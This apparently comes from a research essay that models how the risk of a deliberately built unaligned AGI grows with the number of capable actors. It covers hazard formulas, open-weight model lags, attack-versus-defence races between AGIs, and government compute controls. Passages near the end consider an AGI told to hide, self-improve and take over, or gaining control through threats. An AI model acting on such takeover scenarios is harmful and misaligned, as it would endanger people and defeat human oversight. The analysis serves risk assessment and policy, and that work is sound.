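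The more agents there are who could carry out an initiative, the less often each should act on a sign that it is good. Bostrom and colleagues describe agents who each see a light that is 75% reliable, with green indicating a good initiative and red a bad one. If the initiative is equally likely to be good or bad and the stakes are the same either way, the best rule for 100 agents is for each to act on about 2% of green lights. If the initiative is bad, the chance that at least one of them carries it out is then about 42%, compared with practically 100% if they acted on every green light.

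In that example, p falls almost in inverse proportion to N, so the total never approaches certainty. Successionists have no such reason to defer to everyone else, but a group of them might hold back by the same reasoning if they all wanted a worthy successor and disagreed about whether a particular AI was worthy.

### Draws from an urn

A forum debate about merging Western AGI projects into one was partly about whether separate projects are independent. Scher compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of possible AIs, some aligned and some not. More projects mean more draws, and one bad draw could be catastrophic. He distinguished this from the unilateralist's curse, which comes from differences in what actors believe. He wrote that his problem would look much like the curse if every draw had the same result. But he thought the draws were "somewhat independent", so people should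 take a risk of, for example, 5% as few times as possible.

The chance of at least one misaligned AI depends on how correlated the projects' outcomes are. If ten projects each have a 5% chance of producing a misaligned AI, the chance that at least one does is 40% if their outcomes are independent and 5% if their outcomes always match. If a training method they all share has a 2.5% chance of failing for every project, and each project also has its own separate chance of failing that brings its total to 5%, the chance is about 25%.

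Scher gave a similar example about theft. A spy might have a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single merged project. With three projects, the spy's effort is divided, so the chance might fall to 33% for each, but the chance of at least one theft would be 70%. He stressed that the numbers were invented. The calculation relies on the projects having different defences. If all three had the same weakness, the chance of at least one theft would be closer to 33%.

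One participant replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, so having two or three projects wasn't obviously worse than having one. Another argued that a single responsible developer could improve everyone's odds by sharing an alignment method that works for more capable systems, showing by experiment that ordinary training produces AIs that seek power, or working out safety practices that are also commercially viable. Scher gave these a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing catastrophic risk if they happened. He doubted that companies would hand such valuable methods to competitors, but the discussion made him more optimistic about experimental evidence.

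In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues for a much stronger connection. If advanced AI systems are mostly alike, whether the first is aligned will be highly correlated with whether all the later ones are. This is plausible for accidental misalignment, because developers who copy the same training methods tend to make the same mistakes. It is much less plausible for deliberate misalignment, because someone could take an aligned model and retrain it to stop serving humanity.

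It is more reasonable to assume that actors form their goals independently than that their attempts succeed or fail independently. A person in Brazil and a person in Norway can become successionists without ever hearing of each other. But if both downloaded the same model and rented chips from the same company, they would probably succeed or fail together.

### Actors who arrive late

If actors decide independently, the chance that at least one builds AGI approaches certainty only if the sum of their p values grows without limit or one of them is certain to build. In the next table, p for the i-th actor to become capable starts at 1% and shrinks as i increases, at several different rates.

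| p of the i-th actor | 100 actors | 10,000 actors | 1,000,000 actors | With no limit on actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | Certain |
| 1%/√i | 17.0% | 86.3% | over 99.999% | Certain |
| 1%/i | 5.1% | 9.3% | 13.4% | Certain |
| 1%/i² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.64% |

In the last row, the individual chances add up to 1.645%, so the total chance can't exceed that, however many actors join. In the third row, the total chance approaches certainty as actors join, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance would be only 21% if all eight billion people alive became capable actors.

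Bostrom and colleagues prove that when well-meaning agents misjudge a bad initiative, the chance that at least one of them acts on it rises to 1 as the group grows. The exception is when errors have a maximum size and the initiative is so bad that even the largest error can't make it look good, in which case nobody acts. This exception doesn't cover actors who build AGI deliberately, because their choice is not an error.

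Later actors will probably be less willing to build AGI. The keenest people will save money, learn the skills and build as soon as they can afford to, so later actors should include fewer of them. Later actors will also be able to buy a safe AGI from somebody else, which removes most ordinary reasons for training one. And governments will have had more time to learn to spot dangerous projects.

Later actors will often be individuals or small groups, who face fewer checks and a lower price, and both tend to raise p. Early builders also can't use up the supply of willing people, because others keep becoming willing as they grow up or change their minds.

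A low p might also fail to offset the number of late actors. Suppose 20 large developers, each with a p of 0.05%, are followed by 10,000 small actors. The small actors add more to the total than the developers do unless their average p is 0.0001% or less, which is at least 500 times lower than the developers' p. For p to fall as fast as 1%/i², safeguards would have to improve much faster than the number of actors grows.

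### Which claims of near-certainty survive

The estimates of willingness for individuals and small groups ran from 0.001% to 1%. If all these actors share the same p, and it is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range, its expected value is about 0.145%.

| Actors | Formula with the average p | Averaged over the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 42% |
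| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 74% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 97% |

Reaching a 99% chance of a build would take about 175,000 capable actors. Anyone who claims near-certainty with a few thousand therefore needs good evidence that p isn't near the bottom of the range, not just a plausible average. For example, if there is a 20% chance that all the actors' p values add up to less than 0.1, the chance of a build can't be much above 82%, even if a build is certain in the other cases.

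People vary widely, and groups such as Aum Shinrikyo have attempted mass killing, so it is hard to believe that p is exactly zero for everyone. Effective monitoring of chips and models could more realistically make p tiny for everyone at once. The claim that a build becomes certain "however small p is" therefore holds only if independent actors keep arriving, their willingness doesn't fade too quickly, and no common safeguard stops them all.

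The formula is much more reliable when the total risk is small. Uncertainty about p and moderate differences between actors then barely change the result, as the rows for ten actors show. In this range, doubling the number of similar actors nearly doubles the risk, unless their decisions are very highly correlated. So there can be a strong case for keeping N small even when nobody can show that a large N makes disaster certain.

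## How the risk adds up as the count grows

How soon a deliberate unaligned build becomes likely depends on how fast N, the number of capable actors, grows and how often each gets a chance to build. A simple model of the growth is N(t) = N₀ × g^t, where N₀ is the number of actors who can build AGI at the start, t is the number of years since then, and g is the factor by which the number grows each year. The start may be years from now.

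The growth factor g is the factor by which the cost falls each year, raised to the power α, the exponent of the budget distribution. With α = 1, g is 4.5 if the cost falls 4.5-fold a year, and about 1.5 if methods stop improving and only hardware gets cheaper.

### One decision or a new chance every year

Suppose each actor decides only once whether to build AGI, when it first becomes capable, and builds with probability p. The chance that someone has built AGI by year t is then 1 − (1 − p)^N(t), where N(t) is the number of capable actors. If N starts at 10 and grows by a factor of g = 4.5 each year, and p = 0.1%, the chance reaches 50% after 2.8 years, when there are 693 capable actors. If N then stopped growing, the chance would stay at 50%, because every capable actor would already have decided.

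But an actor who declines to build AGI this year may change its mind next year, after a bankruptcy, a conversion or a change of leader. In the yearly version of the argument, each actor has a chance h of building AGI in every year that it remains capable. If N stopped growing at 693 and h were 0.1%, the chance that at least one actor would build AGI would be 50% in the following year and 87.5% within three years.

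A yearly chance (h) of 0.1% adds up to about 1% over ten years and 3% over thirty. Values of h from 0.001% to 0.1% therefore correspond to a p of 0.01% to 1% over a decade, which is the upper part of the range suggested earlier for individuals and small groups. Using an estimate of p as if it were h would greatly exaggerate the long-run risk.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses both versions to model accidents and loss of control. "State hazard" accrues every month that a model of a given capability is in use, and "step hazard" accrues whenever developers train a stronger one. The risk that an actor deliberately builds AGI probably has both parts too, with a temptation when the actor first becomes able to build it and a smaller continuing chance afterwards.

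### The accumulated risk

In a short time dt, each of the N(t) capable actors has a chance h × dt of building, so together they add about h × N(t) × dt to the risk. Adding this up from the start to year T gives

H(T) = h × N₀ × (g^T − 1)/ln g

where ln g is the natural logarithm of g. The part after h is the total number of years that all the actors have spent being capable. Ten actors growing 4.5-fold a year accumulate 128 such years in two years, so with h = 0.1%, H is 0.128.

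H is not a probability and can exceed 1. The chance that at least one actor has built by year T is

1 − e^(−H(T))

which is 12% when H is 0.128. Statisticians call H the cumulative hazard. In yearly steps it is simply the sum of the yearly chances, as long as they are small, according to *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of the statistics of extreme old age. Gan's example is a hazard of 1% a month, which gives an H of 0.12 over a year and a probability of about 11%.

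The table starts from 10 capable actors and uses h = 0.1%.

| Years | Actors, g = 4.5 | Chance of a build | Actors, g = 1.5 | Chance of a build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 2.3% | 15 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 203 | 12% | 23 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 911 | 45% | 34 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 4,101 | 93% | 51 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 18,453 | over 99.999% | 76 | 15% |
| 10 | 34 million | over 99.999% | 577 | 75% |

With g = 4.5, the chance passes 50% after 3.1 years, or after 4.6 years if h is 0.01% and 6.2 years if h is 0.001%. With g = 1.5, the same three values of h give 8.3, 13.9 and 19.6 years.

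The risk is low at first and then rises quickly. At the faster rate of growth, after the first few years, more than three-quarters of the risk accumulated by any date comes from the twelve months before it, and the chance that somebody has built AGI goes from 10% to 90% in about two years. Years without a build therefore give little assurance about the next year. In the first example, there is an 88% chance that nobody builds AGI in the first two years, but if nobody has built it after three years, there is an 88% chance that somebody will in the fourth.

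### What lower willingness buys

If the number of actors is fixed, making each one a tenth as willing makes the wait ten times as long. Ten actors at h = 0.1% take 69 years to reach a 50% chance of a build, and at 0.01% they take 693. *Nuclear War*, an essay Hellman wrote in the 1980s, makes this point with Russian roulette. Someone who keeps playing with a 600-chambered revolver can expect to live a hundred times as long as someone using one with six chambers, though both eventually die.

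When the number of actors is growing exponentially, the same tenfold cut in h only adds a fixed number of years. For small h, the chance reaches 50% after about

ln(0.69 × ln g/(h × N₀))/ln g

years. Dividing h by ten adds ln 10/ln g to this, which is 1.5 years at g = 4.5 and 5.7 years at g = 1.5. After that time there are ten times as many actors, and they cancel the improvement.

The date is also fairly insensitive to errors in h. A thousandfold error moves it by 4.6 years at the faster rate and by 17 years at the slower one. So if N keeps growing, even people who disagree greatly about human nature may differ little on timing.

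Slowing the growth can gain far more time than reducing h. At h = 0.1%, reducing g from 4.5 to 1.5 moves the 50% date from 3.1 years to 8.3. If g stayed at 4.5, persuasion or deterrence would have to cut h about 2,600-fold to gain as much time. Any later reduction in h also gains more years when g is lower.

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress as high as 60× a year. At that rate, g would be about 90 once cheaper hardware is included, and a tenfold cut in willingness would gain only half a year. Even a year or two of such rapid progress would use up most of the time a modest safeguard could gain.

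N could keep growing even if work at the frontier stopped, because the number of chips could still increase and published methods could still improve. Gan finds a related problem when modeling an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the follower would need less than six months. In Gan's example, both countries gain from a well-monitored agreement until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring is halved. These dates depend on assumed national payoffs, but growing compute would shorten the time to respond under many other assumptions.

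### How long civilisations last

Writers on extraterrestrial life used the same mathematics before anyone applied it to AGI. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), the mathematician Joshua Cooper tries to explain why there is so little evidence of intelligent aliens. He assumes that every species able to travel in space soon learns to engineer its own biology, and that some individual eventually uses the knowledge to destroy everyone. Sotos gives the average lifetime of a civilisation in this model as 8,000 years. If the risk were constant, the whole civilisation would have a one in 8,000 chance of being destroyed each year.

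In a 2019 paper on technical civilisations, Sotos built a more general model with two constant parameters. E is the number of people able to end a civilisation, and P is the chance that each of them does so in a given year. If everyone acts independently, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E × y), and the median lifetime is about 0.7/(E × P). This is the yearly version of the argument about AGI, except that the number of actors doesn't grow.

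In this model, a civilisation has a one in two chance of surviving each median lifetime. After 80 median lifetimes, only about one civilisation in 10^24 would be left, so the galaxy could be silent even if life often began. Sotos estimated that humanity's median lifetime is decades to centuries, depending on how peaceful people are.

The estimate depends heavily on who is counted. In the 2021 essay on superintelligence, Sotos used as one possible value of E the number of people who had published at least five articles involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, about 180,000. If each has a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median lifetime is 3.8 years. If the act also requires $1 billion, E falls to the 2,755 people and families with that much money, and the median rises to 251 years. But if just one of those 2,755 had a 15% chance per year, the median would drop to 4.2 years.

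The larger count already looks doubtful. If 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of destroying civilisation since the end of 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of surviving until now. Either far fewer people have the ability or they are less dangerous than Sotos supposed. Estimates of N for AGI could easily go wrong in the same way, by counting everyone who meets one requirement as capable of building it.

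Sotos also let E grow, which gives the accumulated-risk formula with different symbols. A civilisation's median lifetime falls from 600 years at constant E to less than 200 if E grows by 1% a year. At the growth rates used here for AGI, it falls to about 14 years at g = 1.5 and 4.5 years at g = 4.5. Sotos warned, however, that a model with unlimited growth eventually produces nonsense.

### When the growth stops

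At g = 4.5, the number of capable actors would grow from ten to more than the world's population in less than 14 years. Growth must slow well before then, and if it slows soon enough, the dates change a great deal.

One limit on N is how many actors can afford to build AGI. That number rises as AGI gets cheaper, but the price might stop falling while few can afford it. In the figures Sotos used in 2021, about two dozen people and families had at least $50 billion, and 228 had at least $10 billion. If the price stopped falling when a builder still needed a fortune of $1 billion, N could include a few thousand rich individuals, but not millions.

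An S-shaped curve describes growth towards a ceiling K:

N(t) = K/(1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × g^(−t))

It is almost exponential at first and flattens as N approaches K. The accumulated risk is then

H(T) = (h × K/ln g) × ln(1 + N₀ × (g^T − 1)/K)

The next table gives the number of years until the chance of a build reaches 50%, starting from 10 actors, with and without a ceiling of 1,000.

| Yearly chance (h) | g = 4.5, no ceiling | g = 4.5, ceiling | g = 1.5, no ceiling | g = 1.5, ceiling |
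|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 10 | 13.9 | 18 |
| 0.001% | 6.2 | 72 | 19.6 | 81 |

The ceiling hardly matters in the top row, because about a thousand actors or fewer are enough to make a build likely within a few years. In the bottom row it adds more than sixty years to the wait. Once N has levelled off, a tenfold cut in willingness again makes the remaining wait ten times as long. Norms, laws and monitoring therefore delay a build for much longer if something else has already stopped N from growing.

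If the number of actors is capped at 1,000 but each has a new chance of building AGI every year, one of them will eventually build it. If each actor decides only once, with a p of 0.1% and no newcomers, the total chance that anyone builds it never exceeds about 63%.

Chip owners could limit how many actors can build AGI by rationing chips. But that limit would rise about 7.5-fold a year, on the figures used earlier, unless the supply of chips also stopped growing.

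**Efficiency gains** could also stall. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if most gains come from methods that work best at large scale, then regulation or limits on energy or chip production could slow algorithmic progress. Smaller developers would also benefit less. They estimate that efficiency has improved by a factor of tens of thousands for developers who scale up along the frontier, while small developers have seen gains closer to those from hardware. That would put g nearer to 1.5 for the small actors who are assumed to make up most of N.

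A late stall would help less. Suppose h is 0.01% and N grows 4.5-fold a year for three years, after which methods stop improving and only cheaper hardware adds actors. The 50% date moves from 4.6 years to 6.3. When growth slows, there are already 911 capable actors, and each still poses a risk every year.

### When willingness falls faster than the count rises

The total risk can stay below certainty even if N grows without limit, as long as h falls quickly enough. That risk depends on the yearly total, h × N. If h shrinks by a factor f each year while N grows by a factor g, the yearly total is multiplied by b = g/f each year, so it shrinks when f is larger than g.

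Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, calculated the total risk in such a shrinking series. If each year's risk is b times the previous year's, the total over all future years is 1/(1 − b) times the first year's risk. For ten actors at h = 0.1%, the first year's risk is about 1%. If g is 1.5 and h halves every year, b is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the total is four times the first year's risk, or about 4%.

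The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes the physicist Richard Garwin making the same calculation for nuclear war: a 1% chance this year that falls to 80% of its previous value every year adds up to 5% for all time. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) proved that a constant yearly reduction keeps the eventual probability below 1, whatever the starting probability. If the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate, the eventual probability goes to 1.

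The number of states with nuclear weapons has changed slowly, so Garwin needed only a modest yearly improvement. If the number of actors able to build AGI grows 4.5-fold a year, h has to fall more than 4.5-fold a year just to keep the total from rising. If h fell fivefold a year, the total risk for all time would be about 10%, but after five years each actor's yearly chance would have to be about one in three million. Persuasion could hardly achieve that, but monitoring that caught nearly every attempt might, if it improved as fast as the technology spread.

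Whether slowing the technology would help depends on what makes people safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start from the condition that long-term survival is possible only if the accumulated risk is finite. They argue that if danger depends on the level of technology, and higher levels are eventually safe, then faster progress reduces total risk by shortening the dangerous period. A society that stopped at a risky level would face the same risk every year until a catastrophe occurred. In the revised version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may be high.

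Their 2024 paper also contains an example with the opposite result. Safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, with the multiplier on risk falling as 1/(1 + t)², while dangerous technology advances as (1 + t)^k. The total risk is finite if k is below 1, but infinite if k is above 1, which makes catastrophe certain. Speeding up the technology without speeding up the safety measures can therefore remove any chance of survival. This example fits the spread of AGI better if the main safeguards are treaties, inspections and laws, which take years to negotiate however fast chips improve. If AI systems themselves did most of the monitoring, h might fall along with the price of training, and there would be less to gain from slowing down.

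People can also reduce the risk in response to danger. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow concluded in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was a "mathematical certainty". The Strategist objects that such forecasts treat each year's risk as independent, whereas war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so likely in 1962. A government frightened by a failed attempt to build unaligned AGI might reduce h for everyone. But at g = 4.5, the number of actors it had to watch would multiply by 4.5 for every year it took to respond.

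## Whether the count matters once the first AGI exists

The number of capable actors may stop mattering long before it gets large. The commenter on Bergal's post who raised this objection expected one of the first few capable actors to build AGI, after which things would "either get a lot worse or a lot better very quickly". Later builders would make little difference if things got worse, and if things got better, the first AGI or its owners could presumably stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.

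On this view, the outcome depends on who builds the first AGI. Suppose actors become capable one at a time. Each has a chance q of building some kind of AGI, including a chance p of deliberately building an unaligned one. The chance that the first AGI is deliberately unaligned is then p/q, however many actors might have become capable later. If q is 50% and p is 0.1%, that chance is 0.2%. With the same p, the usual formula gives 95% for 3,000 actors, because it includes actors who become capable after the first AGI exists.

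The commenter's exceptions, a large stock of existing hardware and a temporary ban, could each make N large before anyone builds AGI. That much spare hardware seems unlikely if AGI comes from ever larger training runs, since the first successful run would be near the limit of what anyone can afford. It is more plausible if AGI is held back by the lack of a new idea.

If N grew 4.5-fold a year during a ban, it would rise from 10 to about 900 in three years. A ban could also change who builds AGI first, because it mostly stops people who obey the law. If it cut q from 50% to 0.2% but left p at 0.1%, the first AGI would have a 50% chance of being deliberately unaligned. A well-enforced ban would reduce p too.

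Another participant in the discussion doubted that the first AGI would have much influence if progress were gradual. In their example, one AGI costs $10 billion to deploy, a hundred slightly weaker systems cost $100 million each, and a million still weaker ones cost $10,000 each. Each group costs $10 billion in total, so the best system has only a third of the resources. They added that the example fails if AGI is expensive to develop but cheap to run, because its owner could then run many copies.

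According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model today may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If each copy needed eight chips, a developer with 100,000 could run 12,500 copies at once. The first AGI would therefore probably start with a large workforce, which supports the objection that the count stops mattering once the first AGI exists. But even a large workforce might not be able to find and stop every later project.

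### Whether the leaders stay ahead

If the first AGI does not immediately give its owners decisive control, they might still contain later ones by staying far ahead. Rising spending favours them. Epoch AI argues in an essay on algorithmic progress that better methods lead companies to spend more on compute, because each training run achieves more and cheaper AI can replace other things businesses pay for. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods improved rapidly.

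AGI could push spending on compute much higher. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of American GDP, while all computing hardware accounts for about 0.6%. If businesses spent as much on AI workers as they now spend on human ones, compute spending could rise a hundredfold even without economic growth. But American spending on computing infrastructure reached about 1% of GDP in 2000 and then declined, and AI spending could also level off if customers stop finding new uses for AI.

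Diminishing returns favour the followers. In the "meek models" paper, Gundlach and colleagues compare a leader whose training budget grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The model's measure of performance is its loss, which is lower when it predicts text better:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

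where C is effective training compute, meaning the raw number of calculations adjusted for better methods. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Both developers approach it, so the gap between them eventually closes.

If training runs start at 10^20 FLOP for $1,000, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader spends $70,000 on a run. The gap falls to about 0.09 after ten years, when the leader spends $336 million, and to 0.03 after fifteen years, when the leader spends $195 billion. The timing depends on the exponent, and an older estimate of it delays the peak to about ten years.

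The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to run were catching up with the best models on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But the gap to the best models seemed constant or growing for open models with about the same number of parameters, which the study used as a rough proxy for training budget.

A small difference in loss can also matter a lot. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up by the same research group, proves that actors eventually converge on any measure of performance with a maximum, such as a test score out of 100. On a measure without a maximum, they converge only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. Otherwise, an actor whose compute grows at a faster exponential rate keeps some advantage indefinitely.

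The paper compares two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, this engineer will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible, and will keep preferring the expensive model. How reliable a model looks can also depend on the measure used. Halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so two models that both score above 99% may still differ greatly on a long task that one mistake would ruin.

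Some of the harm an AGI could do has a fixed difficulty. If designing a lethal virus takes a certain level of skill, every AGI above that level can do it, and a better AGI elsewhere does not make the virus less lethal. When AIs compete to find weaknesses in each other's computers, the result depends much more on which AI is better. The actors with the best AGI could therefore keep winning contests of that kind even after others become able to cause a catastrophe.

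### How far behind open weights are

A small actor that can't afford to train an AGI might be able to download one. Open-weight models are currently a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

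Epoch AI found an average lag of four months behind the leaders in the first part of 2026, using its own index. Its *Open-weight models* had estimated the lag at about three months in October 2025. These figures show no clear sign that the leaders are pulling away. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete.

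The lag is often longer on tests that developers cannot easily prepare for. *How far behind are open models* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Open models are also further behind in hacking, which affects whether a late AGI could do serious harm. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared closed models with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag of the earlier GLM-5.2 at four to seven months, down from six to ten for previous open models.

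These comparisons leave out models that laboratories have not released, so the leaders' head start is probably somewhat longer. But even a year is short compared with how long small actors would have to wait for training costs to fall far enough. Once a model is released, the remaining barrier is the hardware to run it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year.

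The lag would be a poor guide to AGI if companies stopped releasing their best weights. A developer that now publishes its model to win customers might keep an AGI to itself, and governments might forbid publication. According to Mozilla, the United States considered banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

### One unaligned AGI among many

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He compares it to North Korea, which is poor and isolated today. With its estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, the country might have ruled the world 200 years ago. The damage a hostile actor can do therefore depends on how powerful it is compared with everyone else.

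Barak treats compute as a rough unit of intelligence and divides it among attackers, defenders and neutral users who mostly want to make money. More capable AI makes both attack and defence more effective, but he expects defenders to maintain order, much as police and armies do now, as long as they keep far more compute than attackers. He adds that very large attacks are disproportionately hard. Killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack, for example, is harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

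The present distribution of compute looks favourable by this measure. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending on compute at a yearly rate 4,000 times what an actor with a $10 million compute budget could spend. But most of a company's compute serves customers or trains new models. If only 1% went to defence, the advantage would shrink to 40 to one. Barak wants developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their compute to safety, and he is not confident that the market will provide it.

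One reader replied that superintelligences might produce a century's worth of technology in five years, including many new ways to kill people. Defenders would have to defend against all of them. If there were ten such technologies and an independent 5% chance of failing to defend against each, the chance of at least one failure would be about 40%. The reader gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825. Deflecting it would have been possible in principle, but nobody then could have learned how in time.

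Barak answered that he does not claim safety is guaranteed. His argument requires attackers to be as outmatched as North Korea is by the United States, a much greater imbalance than that between the United States and Russia. He also expects aligned AIs to discover dangerous technologies first and give people time to prepare. That would help with a new virus if the warning left time to make a vaccine, but not with a technology whose only defence is to stop everyone from using it.

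Destruction is easier than defence, partly because people die easily and cannot be restored from a backup, so an attacker can threaten them in ways that would not work on an AI. An attacker also needs to find only one weakness among all the things a defender has to protect. This does not prove that a small group could kill everyone, since billions of people live in very different places, but an AGI might gain control through threats without killing most of them.

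Defences can also take a long time to reach the people who need them. Barak mentions MD5, a method that computers used to check whether files were authentic. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it by 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

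### Racing an attack against a defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the contest between two AGIs with three lengths of time. A is how long the first AGI needs to prepare and carry out an attack, D is how long the second needs to prepare a defence, and L is how far the second lags behind the first. The first AGI wins if

A < L + D

The model assumes that an attacking AGI and a defending AGI take the same time to become capable, so the length of that time does not matter.

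In one of the paper's examples, the lag before the second AGI (L) averages 60, the time the first needs to attack (A) averages 6, and the time the second needs to defend itself (D) averages 3. The first AGI is almost certain to win. In another example, L averages 15 and A averages 30, with D still at 3. The second AGI can then usually defend itself in time, and the first wins in only about 0.3% of cases. If the lag were 93 days, as it is for the best open model, the first AGI could take up to three months to attack and still win before the second one existed.

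The model assumes that both AGIs seek power, that the first attacks as soon as it can, and that a successful attack disables its rival permanently. An aligned first AGI might refuse to attack, or its owners might not allow it to. A company might see no business reason to sabotage its competitors, and a government might fear that an attack would start a war.

Swapping the roles gives a condition for a late unaligned AGI. Suppose that aligned AGIs already exist and start work on a defence as soon as they appear. An unaligned AGI that arrives L later and then needs time A to attack succeeds if

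D > L + A

Someone who builds an AGI ten years after the first would need an attack that takes more than ten years to defend against. This supports Barak, provided that defenders recognise the threat early and start work. If no defence is possible, the defence time D is infinite and the latecomer succeeds however late it arrives. An actor that steals or downloads the newest model has a much smaller lag L.

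Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that having many superintelligences is probably safer than having one. If each had a 10% chance of being aligned, a lone superintelligence would have a 90% chance of being unaligned, but about a tenth of a large population would be aligned. They admit that fighting between AIs might kill people. Their reasoning also depends on a few aligned AIs being able to protect people from the rest. The four-step argument is most alarming if a single unaligned AI can instead defeat many aligned ones.

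They also discuss a reason to expect the balance to shift toward defence as both sides spend more. If an attacker and a defender each find one security flaw in the same system, they will probably find different ones, so the attack succeeds. But if the defender spends enough to find nearly all the flaws, an attacker has few left to use. This works for a finite piece of software, but it may not work for biology, where defenders cannot replace everyone's immune system.

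The spread of AGI could end in disaster even if everyone knew how to align it. The first AGIs may follow the orders of whoever controls them, and some of those people will want power. If nobody uses an early AGI to prevent others from being built, each owner will have more reason to fear an attack as the number of owners grows, and whoever attacks first may have the advantage. One owner could tell an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over the world. An owner could do this without wanting humanity to disappear, so the chance that an actor starts such a conflict could be much higher than p.

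This argument is in tension with itself. If a surprise attack can give one AGI lasting control, the first few AGIs should have been able to take control before the number of owners grew. If such attacks usually fail, there is less reason to strike first. Still, the number of owners might grow even if a surprise attack could succeed. An early attack might be technically possible but kill so many people that leaders refused to order it, until somebody less scrupulous acquired an AGI. A few governments might also be able to avoid such a conflict by watching one another, as the nine nuclear powers have done so far, while a thousand private owners could not.

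### Whether governments could keep the number small

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decided to, and sorts them by how hard they are to reverse. He imagines this restraint as an international agreement that forbids training above a compute threshold. Governments would gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and restrict research that would make the threshold ineffective.

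| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Losing track of existing chips | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| New, more efficient kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer | Losing track of chip production | Political influence of AI companies |
| Development of a catastrophically dangerous model | Training across many small clusters | States' refusal to allow inspections |
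| Release of such a model | Failure of research restrictions | Lack of deterrence and enforcement |
| Release of AIs that can survive and spread without people | Society's dependence on AI | |
| | Geopolitical changes | |

Better algorithms belong in the first column because nobody can make a published method secret again. As dangerous models come to need less compute, governments must lower the threshold and monitor smaller groups of chips. If AGI took a thousand times as much compute as an unmonitored group of chips can provide, better methods alone would close the gap in about six years by cutting the requirement threefold a year, in three years at tenfold, and in 20 months at sixtyfold, the highest rate Barnett cites. He thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough.

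A dangerous model is hard to take back once it exists. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a developer has no way to prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent anyone from training such models. He counts a model as dangerous if it could help build a catastrophic AI or be modified into one, so an aligned AGI might qualify.

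He recommends several measures that would not stop AI development now:

- Chips should report their location, with a mechanism that their owners cannot switch off.
- Small customers should rent computing from large data centres instead of buying chips.
- Governments should limit the spread of chipmaking equipment to countries likely to accept future inspections.
- The United States and China should begin sharing information about their AI projects.

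Barnett advises acting early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. His plan needs more cooperation than governments have shown, though the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties. In 2026 the White House set up a voluntary review of certain closed models for hacking risks, but it left out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

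*AI* (2026), the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's summary of the meek models research, says that governments may have to regulate data, algorithms and new research findings as well as chips. Such rules would be much harder to enforce, since a research result can fit in an email. The summary also says that the leaders' temporary advantage gives them time to develop safety procedures for powerful models before those models become common.

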